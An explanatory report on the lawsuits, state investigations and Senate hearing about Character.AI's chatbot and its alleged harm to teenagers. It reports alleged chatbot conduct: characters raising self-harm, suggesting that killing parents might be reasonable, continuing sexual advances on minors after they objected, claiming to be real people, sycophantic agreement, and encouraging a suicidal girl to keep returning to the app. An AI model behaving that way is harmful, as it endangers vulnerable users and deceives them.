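# Family lawsuits and state investigations against Character.AI, 2024 to 2025

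## Character.AI, the first lawsuit and the cases that followed

Character.AI is a chatbot service where people hold long written or spoken conversations with artificial characters, including fictional figures, celebrities and invented friends. It is run by Character Technologies, Inc., of Menlo Park, California. Between October 2024 and September 2025, six families sued the company, its two founders and Google in US federal courts, alleging that the service had harmed their children, two of whom died by suicide. The Texas Attorney General opened an investigation in December 2024, a few days after the second suit. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle all of these suits, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy to sell itself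 under court supervision. The service was still running when the company announced the filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

### What a user does and sees

A user opens the app or website and picks a character to talk to. Bobby Allyn of NPR reported in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* that users had made millions of characters by December 2024. Some mimicked parents, girlfriends or therapists, and others embodied an idea such as "unrequited love". The screen looks like an ordinary messaging app. After the user sends a message, three dots appear as if somebody were typing, and then a reply arrives, sometimes with a stammer or an "uhm" in it. The conversation has no set end. In role-play, the user and the character improvise a story together, describing actions as well as speech, and the user can write a "persona" describing who they are in the story. The basic service is free, and a $9.99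 monthly subscription adds faster replies and some extra content.

Anyone can also make a character. Megan Garcia, the first parent to sue, describes each field of the form for creating one in her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). The maker supplies a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a short description and a greeting, which opens every conversation. Another field, the "definition", takes any free text, most often sample dialogue. The maker then chooses whether the character is open to everyone, only to people with a link, or only to the maker. The maker can see how many people have talked to the character but cannot read the conversations.

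The replies come from the company's large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce plausible next words. The maker's text influences the model's replies but doesn't fully control them. Garcia alleged that the replies often didn't follow it at all, so that a maker could instruct a character not to behave sexually and get the opposite. By her account, the greeting is the only thing a character "says" that a user wrote, which is why the site prints the maker's name beside it. She had a motive to make this distinction, because US law treats a company differently when the words are its own. Her description fits how language models work, but it gives little weight to the definition field, which lets a maker shape much of how a character talks and what it talks about.

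Users can also rewrite a character's reply, and the message then carries the label "edited". Garcia acknowledged that the label appears in some of her son's conversations and that she could not tell what the original replies had been. The lawyers in the Texas case told NPR that nobody had edited the logs they cited.

By December 2024, Character.AI displayed a notice under the dialogue box that read "This is an AI and not a real person" and asked users to treat everything as fiction. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. If so, those replies contradicted the notice on the same screen.

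### The founders and the Google deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where Shazeer helped develop the transformer, the design used in most large language models, and De Freitas led work on LaMDA, an early conversational model. They wanted Google to release LaMDA to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to the allegations summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). They left, and their own service went online in September 2022.

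In May 2023 Google began to supply Character.AI with cloud computing and specialised chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 the company announced a deal with Google worth about $2.7 billion. Google obtained a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model, rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the convertible note. It did not become the company's owner. *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at ArentFox Schiff, described the money as intended to buy shares in the startup and to fund its continued operation. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". As of January 2026, Nolan reported, Shazeer was co-leading Gemini, Google's main AI model, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google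 DeepMind.

Garcia's lawyers used two legal theories to try to hold Google liable for another company's app, since a licence and two job offers were not enough by themselves. The first was that Google had supplied components of the app. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable for harm from a finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and that step made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI began at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. She relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own chatbots to show knowledge, and again on the computing power to show help. Selling a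 routine service to customers does not count as substantial help, so she alleged that Google had fitted the service to Character.AI's particular needs.

Google spokesman José Castañeda told CBS News for *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide* that Google and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. The Florida court let both theories go forward in May 2025, and the parties settled before trial.

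Suing the founders raised a different problem, because people who own or run a corporation are not ordinarily liable for what it does. To address this, the Texas families alleged in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) that each founder had personally coded and designed a substantial part of the model and had directed the alleged misconduct. In Florida, jurisdiction was also an issue because both founders live in California. Garcia argued that they had dominated the company so completely, and for an improper purpose, that the court should treat the founders and the company as one.

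### The age ratings

Apple's App Store listed Character.AI as suitable for users aged 12 and over until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and over. Garcia inferred that the change came "in or around July 2024", when children under 17 began to complain in one-star reviews that they could no longer open the app. The Florida court, working from her amended complaint, placed the lower rating "prior to August 2024". No exact day is on record, but the change came within weeks of the Google deal and about five months after Garcia's son died.

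Unlike Apple, Google Play still rated Character.AI "Teen" in September 2025, CBS News reported. The families' lawyers interpreted that rating as safe from age 13. The app therefore had different minimum ages on Android phones and iPhones for a year or more.

Garcia's complaint repeatedly describes the app as marketed for "children under the age of 13". Apple's label for the app was 12 and over, so the only children under 13 it covered were twelve-year-olds. Garcia also alleges, on "information and belief", that the company obtained the lower rating by misdescribing its product. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff believes and hopes to prove later with the other side's documents.

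### The Garcia suit

Garcia, who lives in Orlando, filed her suit on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. She alleged that he became dependent on characters drawn from the television series *Game of Thrones*, that their messages to him turned sexual although he had made clear that he was a minor, and that one character kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it. Her lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which sues technology companies on behalf of families, and the Tech Justice Law Project. Seven weeks later the same lawyers filed the Texas complaint against the same defendants. It reused much of the Florida complaint, including most of its argument about the product and, on the first page, its case number.

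### The legal ideas behind the suits

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which states what the plaintiff alleges. Defendants usually respond first by asking the judge to dismiss it. To decide, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would add up to a plausible claim. In its account of Sewell's life, the Florida court was therefore repeating Garcia's allegations, without finding that they were correct.

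Most of the families' claims treat Character.AI as a defective product. An ordinary negligence claim requires proof that the defendant was careless, but under strict product liability the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes even if it was careful. Courts generally do not count words, ideas or images as products, however, and judges have refused on this ground to hold the makers of video games and of *Dungeons & Dragons* books strictly liable for what players did. The families therefore targeted the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, its lack of a way to block indecent content and its characters' human mannerisms. Design is hard to separate from words in a chatbot case, because any harm a design choice did to these children reached them through what the characters said.

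Failure to warn is a related claim that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell buyers or parents. Causation is central to this claim, because a parent who already knew of the risk, or who would never have read the warning, cannot blame the injury on its absence. Garcia pleaded that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known what it could do.

Section 230 is a US statute that generally shields online services from liability for content that somebody else supplied, such as a libel posted by a forum member. It does not protect an "information content provider", meaning whoever creates or develops the content, and both Garcia and the Texas families pleaded that Character.AI was one. This is why Garcia emphasised the greeting. If the model writes everything after that first line, the words are the company's and it cannot attribute them to a third party. A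 defendant could reply that users write the character definitions, and that reply would be strongest when a character's maker had asked for the behaviour at issue.

Online companies often include an arbitration clause in their terms of use, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. There is no jury, and the public can usually read little about the case. But minors have a right to disaffirm most contracts, which means canceling them because they were under age when they agreed. The parents used this right in their complaints. A.F., the mother of the older Texas child, disaffirmed every agreement her son might have made with the company as a minor. Garcia did the same for Sewell, noting that he would still have been a minor. Both mothers also said they had never accepted any terms themselves.

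### The five suits

Two families, one from Upshur County and one from Gregg County, brought the Texas case as a single complaint in one court. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a Senate subcommittee that she was the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company for endangering a child. Because the Texas case covers two children, the five suits settled together concern six children.

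Families filed three of the suits over two days in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) dated them to Monday the 15th and Tuesday the 16th. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) dates the suit over Juliana Peralta of Colorado to the Monday, and its *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) dates the New York suit to the Tuesday. Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* dates the other Colorado suit to the Monday as well, and that suit's case number comes immediately before Juliana's.

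| Suit | Federal court | Filed | Child | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Middle District of Florida | 22 October 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, died at 14 | Dismissed after settlement, January 2026; settlement still pending in February 2026 |
| A.F. and A.R. | Eastern District of Texas | 9 December 2024 | J.F., 17, and B.R., 11 | Settled in principle, January 2026 |
| E.S. and K.S. | District of Colorado | 15 September 2025 | "T.S.", 13 | Settlement signed; awaiting court approval, July 2026 |
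| Montoya | District of Colorado | 15 September 2025 | Juliana Peralta, died at 13 | Settlement signed; awaiting court approval, July 2026 |
| P.J. | Northern District of New York | 16 September 2025 | "Nina", 15 | Settled in principle, January 2026 |

The settlements were agreements in principle, meaning the parties still had to finalize the terms, and in January 2026 judges had yet to approve any of them, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case at once but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February an Orlando law firm was still arguing there over its share of the fees, as Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records. The Colorado cases had moved furthest by the summer. The parties told the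 judges that they had signed their agreements and were waiting for approval of "a minor settlement", MLex reported in *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). "Minor" refers to age, and courts review a settlement made for a child because a child cannot make a binding agreement alone.

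## What the families alleged in court and told the Senate

### The two Texas children

The Texas case is mostly about J.F., who was 17 when his mother sued. *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) describes him as a kind, affectionate boy with "high functioning autism" who thrived when his parents began teaching him at home. His parents allowed no social media, limited his screen time and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, so J.F. could install it without asking. He did so around April 2023, when he was 15, without his parents' knowledge.

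The families alleged that within months he almost stopped talking, hid in his room, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He raged about the limits on his screen time and threatened to report his parents for child abuse. His parents took him to a psychologist and other therapists, who could not explain his behavior. In September 2023 his mother, A.F., took his phone to look for a reason, and he pushed her. When she took it again in late October, he punched, kicked and bit her, and somebody had to restrain him. In early November she took it while he slept and found a message urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI.

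The screenshots she saved show chats with several characters. One, called Shonie, wrote that it had harmed itself when it was sad and that this had felt good for a moment. The families alleged that J.F. had not brought up self-harm. Another character blamed his parents for his self-harm. When he wrote that he planned to show them his injuries so they could help, it replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he agreed. A character presented as a psychologist wrote that his parents had almost stolen his childhood, and another cited Bible passages to argue that Christians were sexist and hypocritical. A character in a family role-play made a sexual advance and continued after he objected.

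The lawyers described the most notorious screenshot, which concerns killing J.F.'s parents, in three ways. A heading in the complaint states that the service "encouraged" J.F. to murder them. The introduction states that it "informed" him that murder was a reasonable response to limits on his time online. A later paragraph, the most careful of the three, alleges only that the service suggested killing them "might be a reasonable response". The families did not allege that any character gave J.F. a plan or told him outright to kill his parents, although one modelled on the singer Billie Eilish kept urging him to "just do something" about them.

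The lawyers also included replies that don't fit the pattern. One character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to "call a hotline or something" first. Another criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. The lawyers argued that such replies arose by chance in particular conversations and that the service had no system-wide protection. That seems right, because whether J.F. heard about a hotline depended on which character he was talking to.

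The other child, B.R., gets only eight paragraphs in the complaint. She was nine when an older child at a youth group run by her mother showed her the app. She downloaded it, "presumably registering as a user older than she was", and used it for almost two years, until her mother found out in October 2024. The families alleged that it consistently exposed her to "hypersexualized interactions" and that she developed sexualised behaviour early as a result. They gave no evidence of what she read, and did not quote any chats, name a character or describe a particular conversation. The lawyers may have wanted to protect her, or may not have had the messages, since they said the company held most of the data.

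### The claims and the demand to close the service

The families brought ten claims:

| Claim | Against | What the families alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective design | Character.AI, Google | The app was unreasonably dangerous, and safer designs were available |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | All defendants | They knew of the dangers and presented the app as safe for children |
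| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Character.AI | It collected data from children under 13 without telling parents or getting their consent |
| Aiding and abetting | Google | It supplied money and computing power while knowing the risks |
| Negligence per se (carelessness shown by breaking a safety law) | Character.AI | It broke laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors |
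| Negligent design | All defendants | A reasonable company would have built a safer product |
| Negligent failure to warn | All defendants | A reasonable company would have warned users and parents |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All defendants | They recklessly targeted children and used their data |
| Unjust enrichment | All defendants | They trained the model on the children's data and kept the benefit |
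| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | All defendants | They passed characters off as real people and as therapists |

Some of these claims were weaker than others. The privacy act covers only children under 13, so it could apply only to B.R., and Congress left its enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the states. The families also asked for "wrongful death damages" although both children were alive, presumably because the phrase was left over from the Florida complaint.

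Besides money, the families wanted a court order barring the defendants from operating or distributing Character.AI until they could show they had fixed its defects. The order would cover adults too, unless the company found a reliable way to tell who was a minor. The families also sought "algorithmic disgorgement", which means deleting models built with improperly obtained data.

### The argument about design

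To win their design claims, the families had to connect what the children read to choices the company had made. They began with the training data. A model trained on abusive or sexual material can reproduce it unless the developers filter the data or the replies. The lawyers called this "garbage in, garbage out". The principle is correct, but they had little evidence about this company's data. The articles they cited to support the argument concern a collection of books, an image dataset and the practices of large technology companies.

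The families also relied on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, which can result from training it on the answers people prefer. This fits some of J.F.'s chats well. When he wrote that his parents were "overprotective to a degree", a character replied that they were "way too protective". But sycophancy doesn't explain why the model continued the sexual advance after he objected, or why it was the first to bring up self-harm. It is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' claim that the replies were "not a natural result of J.F.'s conversations", since a sycophantic reply follows from what the user says. The families could answer that the model both echoed his anger and reproduced bad material from its training, but then each message would need its own explanation.

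The families alleged that the company put long conversations ahead of safety. Character.AI didn't appear to sell advertising, which is the usual reason to keep people on an app. The lawyers put its running costs at $30 million a month and its paying subscribers at about 139,000, who would bring in less than $1.4 million a month. They argued that the real return was data from intimate conversations, which could train better models, and that this explained Google's $2.7 billion deal. By these figures, subscriptions could not cover the costs, but a startup losing money in order to grow would have similar accounts, so the figures don't show that anybody traded safety for longer chats.

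The evidence on age checks is much stronger. The service relied on whatever age a user typed in. In August 2024, a tester for the families opened an account as a child who had turned 13 that day. The service recommended characters that became sexual in a session of less than an hour. In one of these chats, the tester wrote 80 words and the character wrote 4,135. The service showed pop-up notices that a filter had caught some of the messages, but the tester could continue the conversation.

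Other tests examined whether characters ignore their makers' instructions, as Garcia had also alleged. A tester instructed one character never to kiss anybody, another never to tell a story and a third never to swear, and all three broke their instructions. In a second conversation, the character told not to swear resisted a little before swearing, so the instructions had some effect. The tests support the families' claim that the model, and therefore the company, had final control over the characters' behavior.

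Lawyers with a case to make chose these tests, which show what could happen but not how often it did. Shelby Knox and Amanda Kloer of ParentsTogether, a nonprofit, told CBS News that they posed as children and teenagers for 50 hours of conversations and logged more than 600 instances of harm, about one every five minutes (*A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*, 2025). They are advocates too, and they decided what counted as harm, but the problem could still be common under a much stricter count. The timing of the tests matters more for J.F. His mother discovered the app in November 2023, before any of them, and the company changed its settings in July 2024. The tests are therefore weak evidence about the version he used. B.R. was still using the service when the lawyers ran their tests.

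The families also said the company could have chosen safer designs, such as admitting only adults, charging a fee as a crude age check, offering parental controls, or stopping characters from using "I" and "um". Banning "I" would leave little of a role-play service, since a fictional character can hardly talk without it. Parental controls and a proper age check are more persuasive suggestions, because the company could have added them and kept the service working for adults.

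### Whether the app caused the harm

The complaint discusses causation only briefly. It gives two reasons to think the design caused the injuries: the children's mental health declined after they started using the app, and their conversations also suggest that the design was the cause. The case settled before a trial could test either reason.

The account of J.F.'s decline compares him before and after he began using the app. He was also a teenager with autism who had left school and was fighting with his parents over screens, and this comparison can't separate those influences from the app's. The complaint describes exhibits that include test transcripts and news articles but no medical records. His conversations are better evidence because their content matches what he did. He planned to show his parents his injuries, a character advised against it, and he accepted the advice.

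A.F. testified to the Senate as "Jane Doe" in September 2025. She added that her son had never harmed himself before, and that he began at "the exact same time" as the screenshot in which a character introduced the idea (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). This timing is more specific than a general decline over several months. However, she attributed the message to the Billie Eilish character, while her complaint attributes it to Shonie. She may have confused two characters her son talked to, and the discrepancy doesn't change what the screenshot contains.

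By the time of the hearing, nearly two years after A.F. found the chats, J.F. had spent six months in residential treatment and needed constant monitoring. The harm may have lasted, he may have found other ways to reach the app, or something else may also have been wrong. A.F. could not search his iPad for more evidence because he had changed the passcode and refused to unlock it.

### Juliana Peralta

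Juliana Peralta of Thornton, Colorado, was a 13-year-old honour-roll student who loved art and music. She downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 without telling her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta. They charged the family's devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya sometimes checked the apps on her daughter's phone. She noticed Juliana texting more than usual and assumed it was with friends. Juliana died by suicide on 8 November 2023, after less than three months of conversations with Hero, a character based on one in the video game *Omori*.

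Journalists at two news organisations read about 300 pages of Juliana's chats. CBS News reported that she wrote at first about friends and difficult classes, and later told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. According to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), Hero's tone stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker. Hero asked her to stop thinking that way and promised they would work through it "together, you and I". It also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and advised her to see the therapist her mother had found. She died about a week before the appointment.

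Neither news organisation reported that Hero encouraged Juliana to die, which makes the case quite different from J.F.'s. Her parents mainly alleged that the service did not direct her to help, tell them, report her plan to the authorities or end the conversation. Montoya compared her daughter's messages to talking to a wall. "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization," she said. Facebook, TikTok and Google had for years shown helpline numbers to people who typed words about suicide. Character.AI added a similar pop-up in about October 2024, The Washington Post reported, roughly two years after its launch and almost a year after Juliana's death.

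Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the newspaper that the right support at a critical moment, from a human or a chatbot, can help a person survive. She said chatbots seemed to put the special relationship with the user ahead of "the person staying alive". If she is right, a better response might have helped Juliana, though nobody can know whether it would have saved her.

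The parents also alleged that Hero drew her away from everybody else. They said it repeatedly encouraged her to return to the app, until she felt unable to tell family, friends or teachers how she was. Their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center said that she expressed suicidal thoughts only to characters. However, she had made a handful of posts about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, one of which appeared to refer to suicide. Her mother found them much later. Hero also advised her to talk to people and see the therapist, which counts against the idea that it simply isolated her, although its constant invitations to come back support that idea.

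Montoya said that 10 to 20 characters had sexually explicit conversations with Juliana and that she never started one. CBS News described the pages it read as conversations with Hero, so those pages can't show what the other characters wrote. The lawyers also pointed to the phrase "I will shift", which both Juliana and Sewell Setzer had written repeatedly in their journals. The police understood it as referring to moving one's consciousness into a desired reality. Juliana discussed the idea with Hero, according to her parents' complaint, but people also discuss it on online forums, where she could have come across it.

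Her parents asked for damages and changes to the app. Montoya told CBS News that she wanted the company to admit wrongdoing and to have a human step in whenever a user mentions suicide.

### Nina, T.S. and the Virginia suit

The mother of "Nina", from Saratoga County, New York, thought the app helped her daughter with creative writing. She alleged that characters drawn from *Harry Potter* and other stories engaged Nina in sexual role-play and tried to turn her against her family, once by suggesting her mother was "clearly mistreating and hurting you". In December 2024 the mother read about Sewell's death and blocked the app for good. Nina, who had written that "those ai bots made me feel loved", attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care.

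Nina survived and stopped using Character.AI, and the Social Media Victims Law Center says she is "back to her old self". Her recovery fits the claim that the app was the problem, and J.F.'s case lacks such evidence. But she was most ill right after losing access, which shows how attached she was but not what the attachment had done to her before then. A hospital stay and her mother's attention could also have helped her recover.

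T.S., a 13-year-old from Larimer County, Colorado, needed a smartphone for life-saving health apps. Her parents blocked internet and app access through Google's Family Link and vetted every app she requested. In August 2025 they discovered that she was using Character.AI anyway. They alleged that characters had obscene conversations with her that left her isolated and confused. The injury they described is less severe than those in the other suits, but her parents had taken extensive precautions.

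On 19 December 2025, a mother identified as D.W. filed another suit in federal court in Norfolk, Virginia, claiming negligence and strict liability (Mealey's, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child*, 2025). Her son, A.W., was 11. According to The Independent's *Mom sues Character.AI after 11-year-old son found sexting with ‘Whitney Houston’*, D.W. had seen him chatting with a character based on the singer during a long drive and allowed it because the app looked like a children's app for talking to celebrities. A few days later, her other child showed her sexual conversations on his phone. A filter had cut off parts of the character's messages, but the character had kept producing more. D.W. believed that her son had used the app for "a week or two at most", but said that he had since become angry and withdrawn and had started seeing a therapist. Such brief use makes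 it harder to attribute a lasting change in personality to the app, though the messages could still have harmed an 11-year-old.

D.W. asked for damages and an order taking the service off the market until the defendants fixed it. JURIST's report on the January 2026 settlements listed the suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, but not the Virginia case. No settlement or ruling in that case has been reported. If it was still open in October 2026, the company's bankruptcy filing would have paused it against the company, because such a filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor.

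### The Senate hearing and the bills that followed

On 16 September 2025, the day Nina's family sued, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots. Its chairman, Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, had invited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and representatives of other companies, but they declined. The parents testified under oath, which gives their accounts more weight than an unsworn complaint, but no witness was there to dispute them.

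Speaking publicly for the first time, A.F. told the senators that she and her husband had used screen limits and parental controls, but that the app had still got past them. She said she was not against AI and compared safeguards to seat belts, which had not stopped innovation in cars. She asked for a comprehensive law on children's online safety that would require safety testing and third-party certification before companies release AI products. She had been forced into arbitration herself and wanted families to keep the right to sue in open court.

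Megan Garcia, a lawyer, attributed the death of her son, Sewell, to "prolonged abuse by AI chatbots" in her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). She told the subcommittee that the companies had designed chatbots to "blur the lines between human and machine" and to keep children online. When Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the character never told him that it was an AI and that he should get help from a human. She urged Congress to make companies put safety and transparency before profit, as it had done with tobacco and unsafe toys. She also said she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. Matthew Raine testified that his 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

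Two expert witnesses supported parts of the parents' argument about design. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said adolescents are unusually sensitive to positive social feedback and find it hard to stop, and that chatbots agree with them about almost everything. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said three in four teenagers had used AI companions (chatbots built for personal conversation). He asked Congress to limit minors' access to them. Most of the test results he described concerned Meta's chatbot, not Character.AI.

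Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used the hearing to promote his AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause. The following month, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages and disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with minors, or solicit them to harm themselves, would face criminal penalties, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026).

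The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 with parents watching. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the vote was 22–0. Hawley presented the bill as a response to cases like the parents'. Civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's language was too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The age checks would also affect adults, since a service can't identify minors without checking everyone.

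The committee vote is the furthest the GUARD Act is reported to have gone. In June the House passed its own package on children's online safety, which already faced a competing Senate measure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some aimed at chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In mid-November 2026 senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

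## How Character.AI, its founders and Google answered

The defendants never had to answer the families' evidence before a jury. In Texas they argued that a private arbitrator should hear the case instead of a court. In Florida they argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit and that a chatbot app is not a product. Google also argued that Garcia had sued the wrong company. Outside court, Character.AI expressed sympathy, added protections for teenagers and eventually stopped them from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

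### The arbitration dispute in Texas

On 10 March 2025 Character.AI asked the Texas court to send both children's claims to arbitration. In its motion, which A.F. attached to her Senate testimony, the company gave its version of how the children signed up. J.F. opened an account on 1 July 2023 and had to tick a box accepting the terms of service. B.R. opened hers on 19 August 2024, when the sign-up screen had a notice that continuing meant agreeing to the terms. Near the top of the terms was a note that they contained an arbitration clause.

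Character.AI's dates don't match those in the complaint. The families alleged that J.F. downloaded the app around April 2023, but the company said it had no mobile app until 23 May. He may have started on the website, in which case Apple's 12+ rating can't explain how he first got access, although it could explain why his phone later allowed the app. The complaint also alleged that B.R. had used the service for almost two years, but her account was about two months old when her mother found out. The company acknowledged that either child might have used the service without an account or through another one. It also said that J.F. had given a false name and disguised his email address.

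Character.AI mainly argued that an arbitrator, rather than a court, should decide whether the arbitration clause bound a child. A minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it, so the company treated the parents' disaffirmance as a defence to an existing contract. Under that contract, "all issues are for the arbitrator to decide", including whether the clause was enforceable. Under a 2010 Supreme Court decision, *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson*, courts must enforce such a provision unless the other side challenges it specifically, and the parents had disaffirmed their children's agreements as a whole. Two federal appeals courts had already sent disputes about a child's age to arbitrators on this reasoning.

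The argument was a well-supported reading of the law, though its result looks circular, since a child has to obey one part of a contract to argue that none of it applies. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) reports that a federal judge in California accepted the same argument in another company's case that December.

In case the Texas judge decided the question himself, Character.AI also argued that a minor can't cancel a contract and keep its benefits. A federal appeals court had held that children who went on using Facebook had not cancelled its terms. Somebody had used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after her family sued, and J.F.'s complaint said he would return to the service at the first chance. The families had presented such evidence to show compulsion, and Character.AI used it to show consent.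 In doing so, the company also admitted that the account of B.R., who was 11, still worked after her family had told a court her age, although it may not yet have known which account was hers.

*Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (MLex, 2025) reports the parents' reply that the arbitration clause was "buried" in the terms and could not bind children. They called the defendants' strategy "heads I win, tails you lose". If the judge agreed with the parents, Character.AI could appeal immediately, and it argued in its motion that the case would have to stop during the appeal. The parents therefore agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable.

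On 23 April, Judge Roy S. Payne granted requests by Character.AI, its founders and Google to arbitrate the claims, in a brief order that referred to reasons he had given orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The parents had already conceded the question of who should decide, so the order gives little indication of whether the company would have won a full argument.

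The arbitrator ruled for J.F. By 1 October his family had told the court of a partial award and asked it to lift the stay that had paused their case, Mealey's reported in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The court lifted the stay later that month, but B.R.'s claims remained on hold.

Accounts of the arbitrator's finding differ. Mealey's (2025) reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* that J.F.'s claims fell outside the arbitration provision. A.F. described the clause as "not enforceable against my son" in written answers to a senator, signed by her lawyers and published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). A finding that the clause could not bind a child would help many more families than a finding that it did not cover these claims, although an arbitrator's decision does not bind courts in other cases.

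The dispute over whether to arbitrate delayed A.F.'s case by most of a year, though arbitration can be quicker than a trial. She wrote that Character.AI had been slow to pay the arbitrator's fees, and that after ten months she was back where the case would have started.

### The $100 cap, the deposition and the chat logs

A.F. told the Senate that the company wanted to hold her son to a contract that "caps Character.AI's liability at $100". A spokesperson told Ars Technica (*After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*) that the company had never offered her $100 or asserted that its liability in her case was limited to that sum. Both statements can be true, because A.F. was describing a term in the contract and the company was describing what it had said in her case. In its March motion, the company relied on the arbitration clause and did not mention a cap. A.F.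 still had reason to worry, because the company could have tried to use the cap later if the arbitrator had enforced the contract.

She also testified that Character.AI had compelled her son to sit for a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. In later answers she added that the company questioned him for no more than ten minutes. Defendants can ordinarily question a person who sues them, and the arbitration concerned what J.F. had agreed to. Still, it is hard to see why written answers would not have been enough for such a short session.

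The spokesperson also denied that the company had ever refused Garcia access to her son's chat logs, which contradicts her testimony that it had withheld his last messages as trade secrets.

### The free speech defence

In Florida, Character.AI moved to dismiss Garcia's amended complaint on 24 January 2025. It argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because they sought to hold the company liable for speech, which the public has a right to receive. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyers wrote, according to Courthouse News. They cited many cases in which courts had dismissed suits against media and technology companies, including some over a minor's suicide. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agreed that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported the company. The defendants also warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry,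 the Free Speech Center reported.

This argument has force, because a company that had to pay whenever a fictional character's words contributed to a death might remove dark or upsetting stories for adults too. Garcia replied that the company could not rely on its users' rights and that a language model's output was not speech in any case.

In the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, issued on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected Garcia's first point. She held that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had once won the right to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve.

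Conway left open whether the model's output was speech, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". The defendants had compared their characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, but had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". For Conway, the question was how chatbots resembled media that the First Amendment already protects. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants had not shown that the same reasoning applied to a chatbot.

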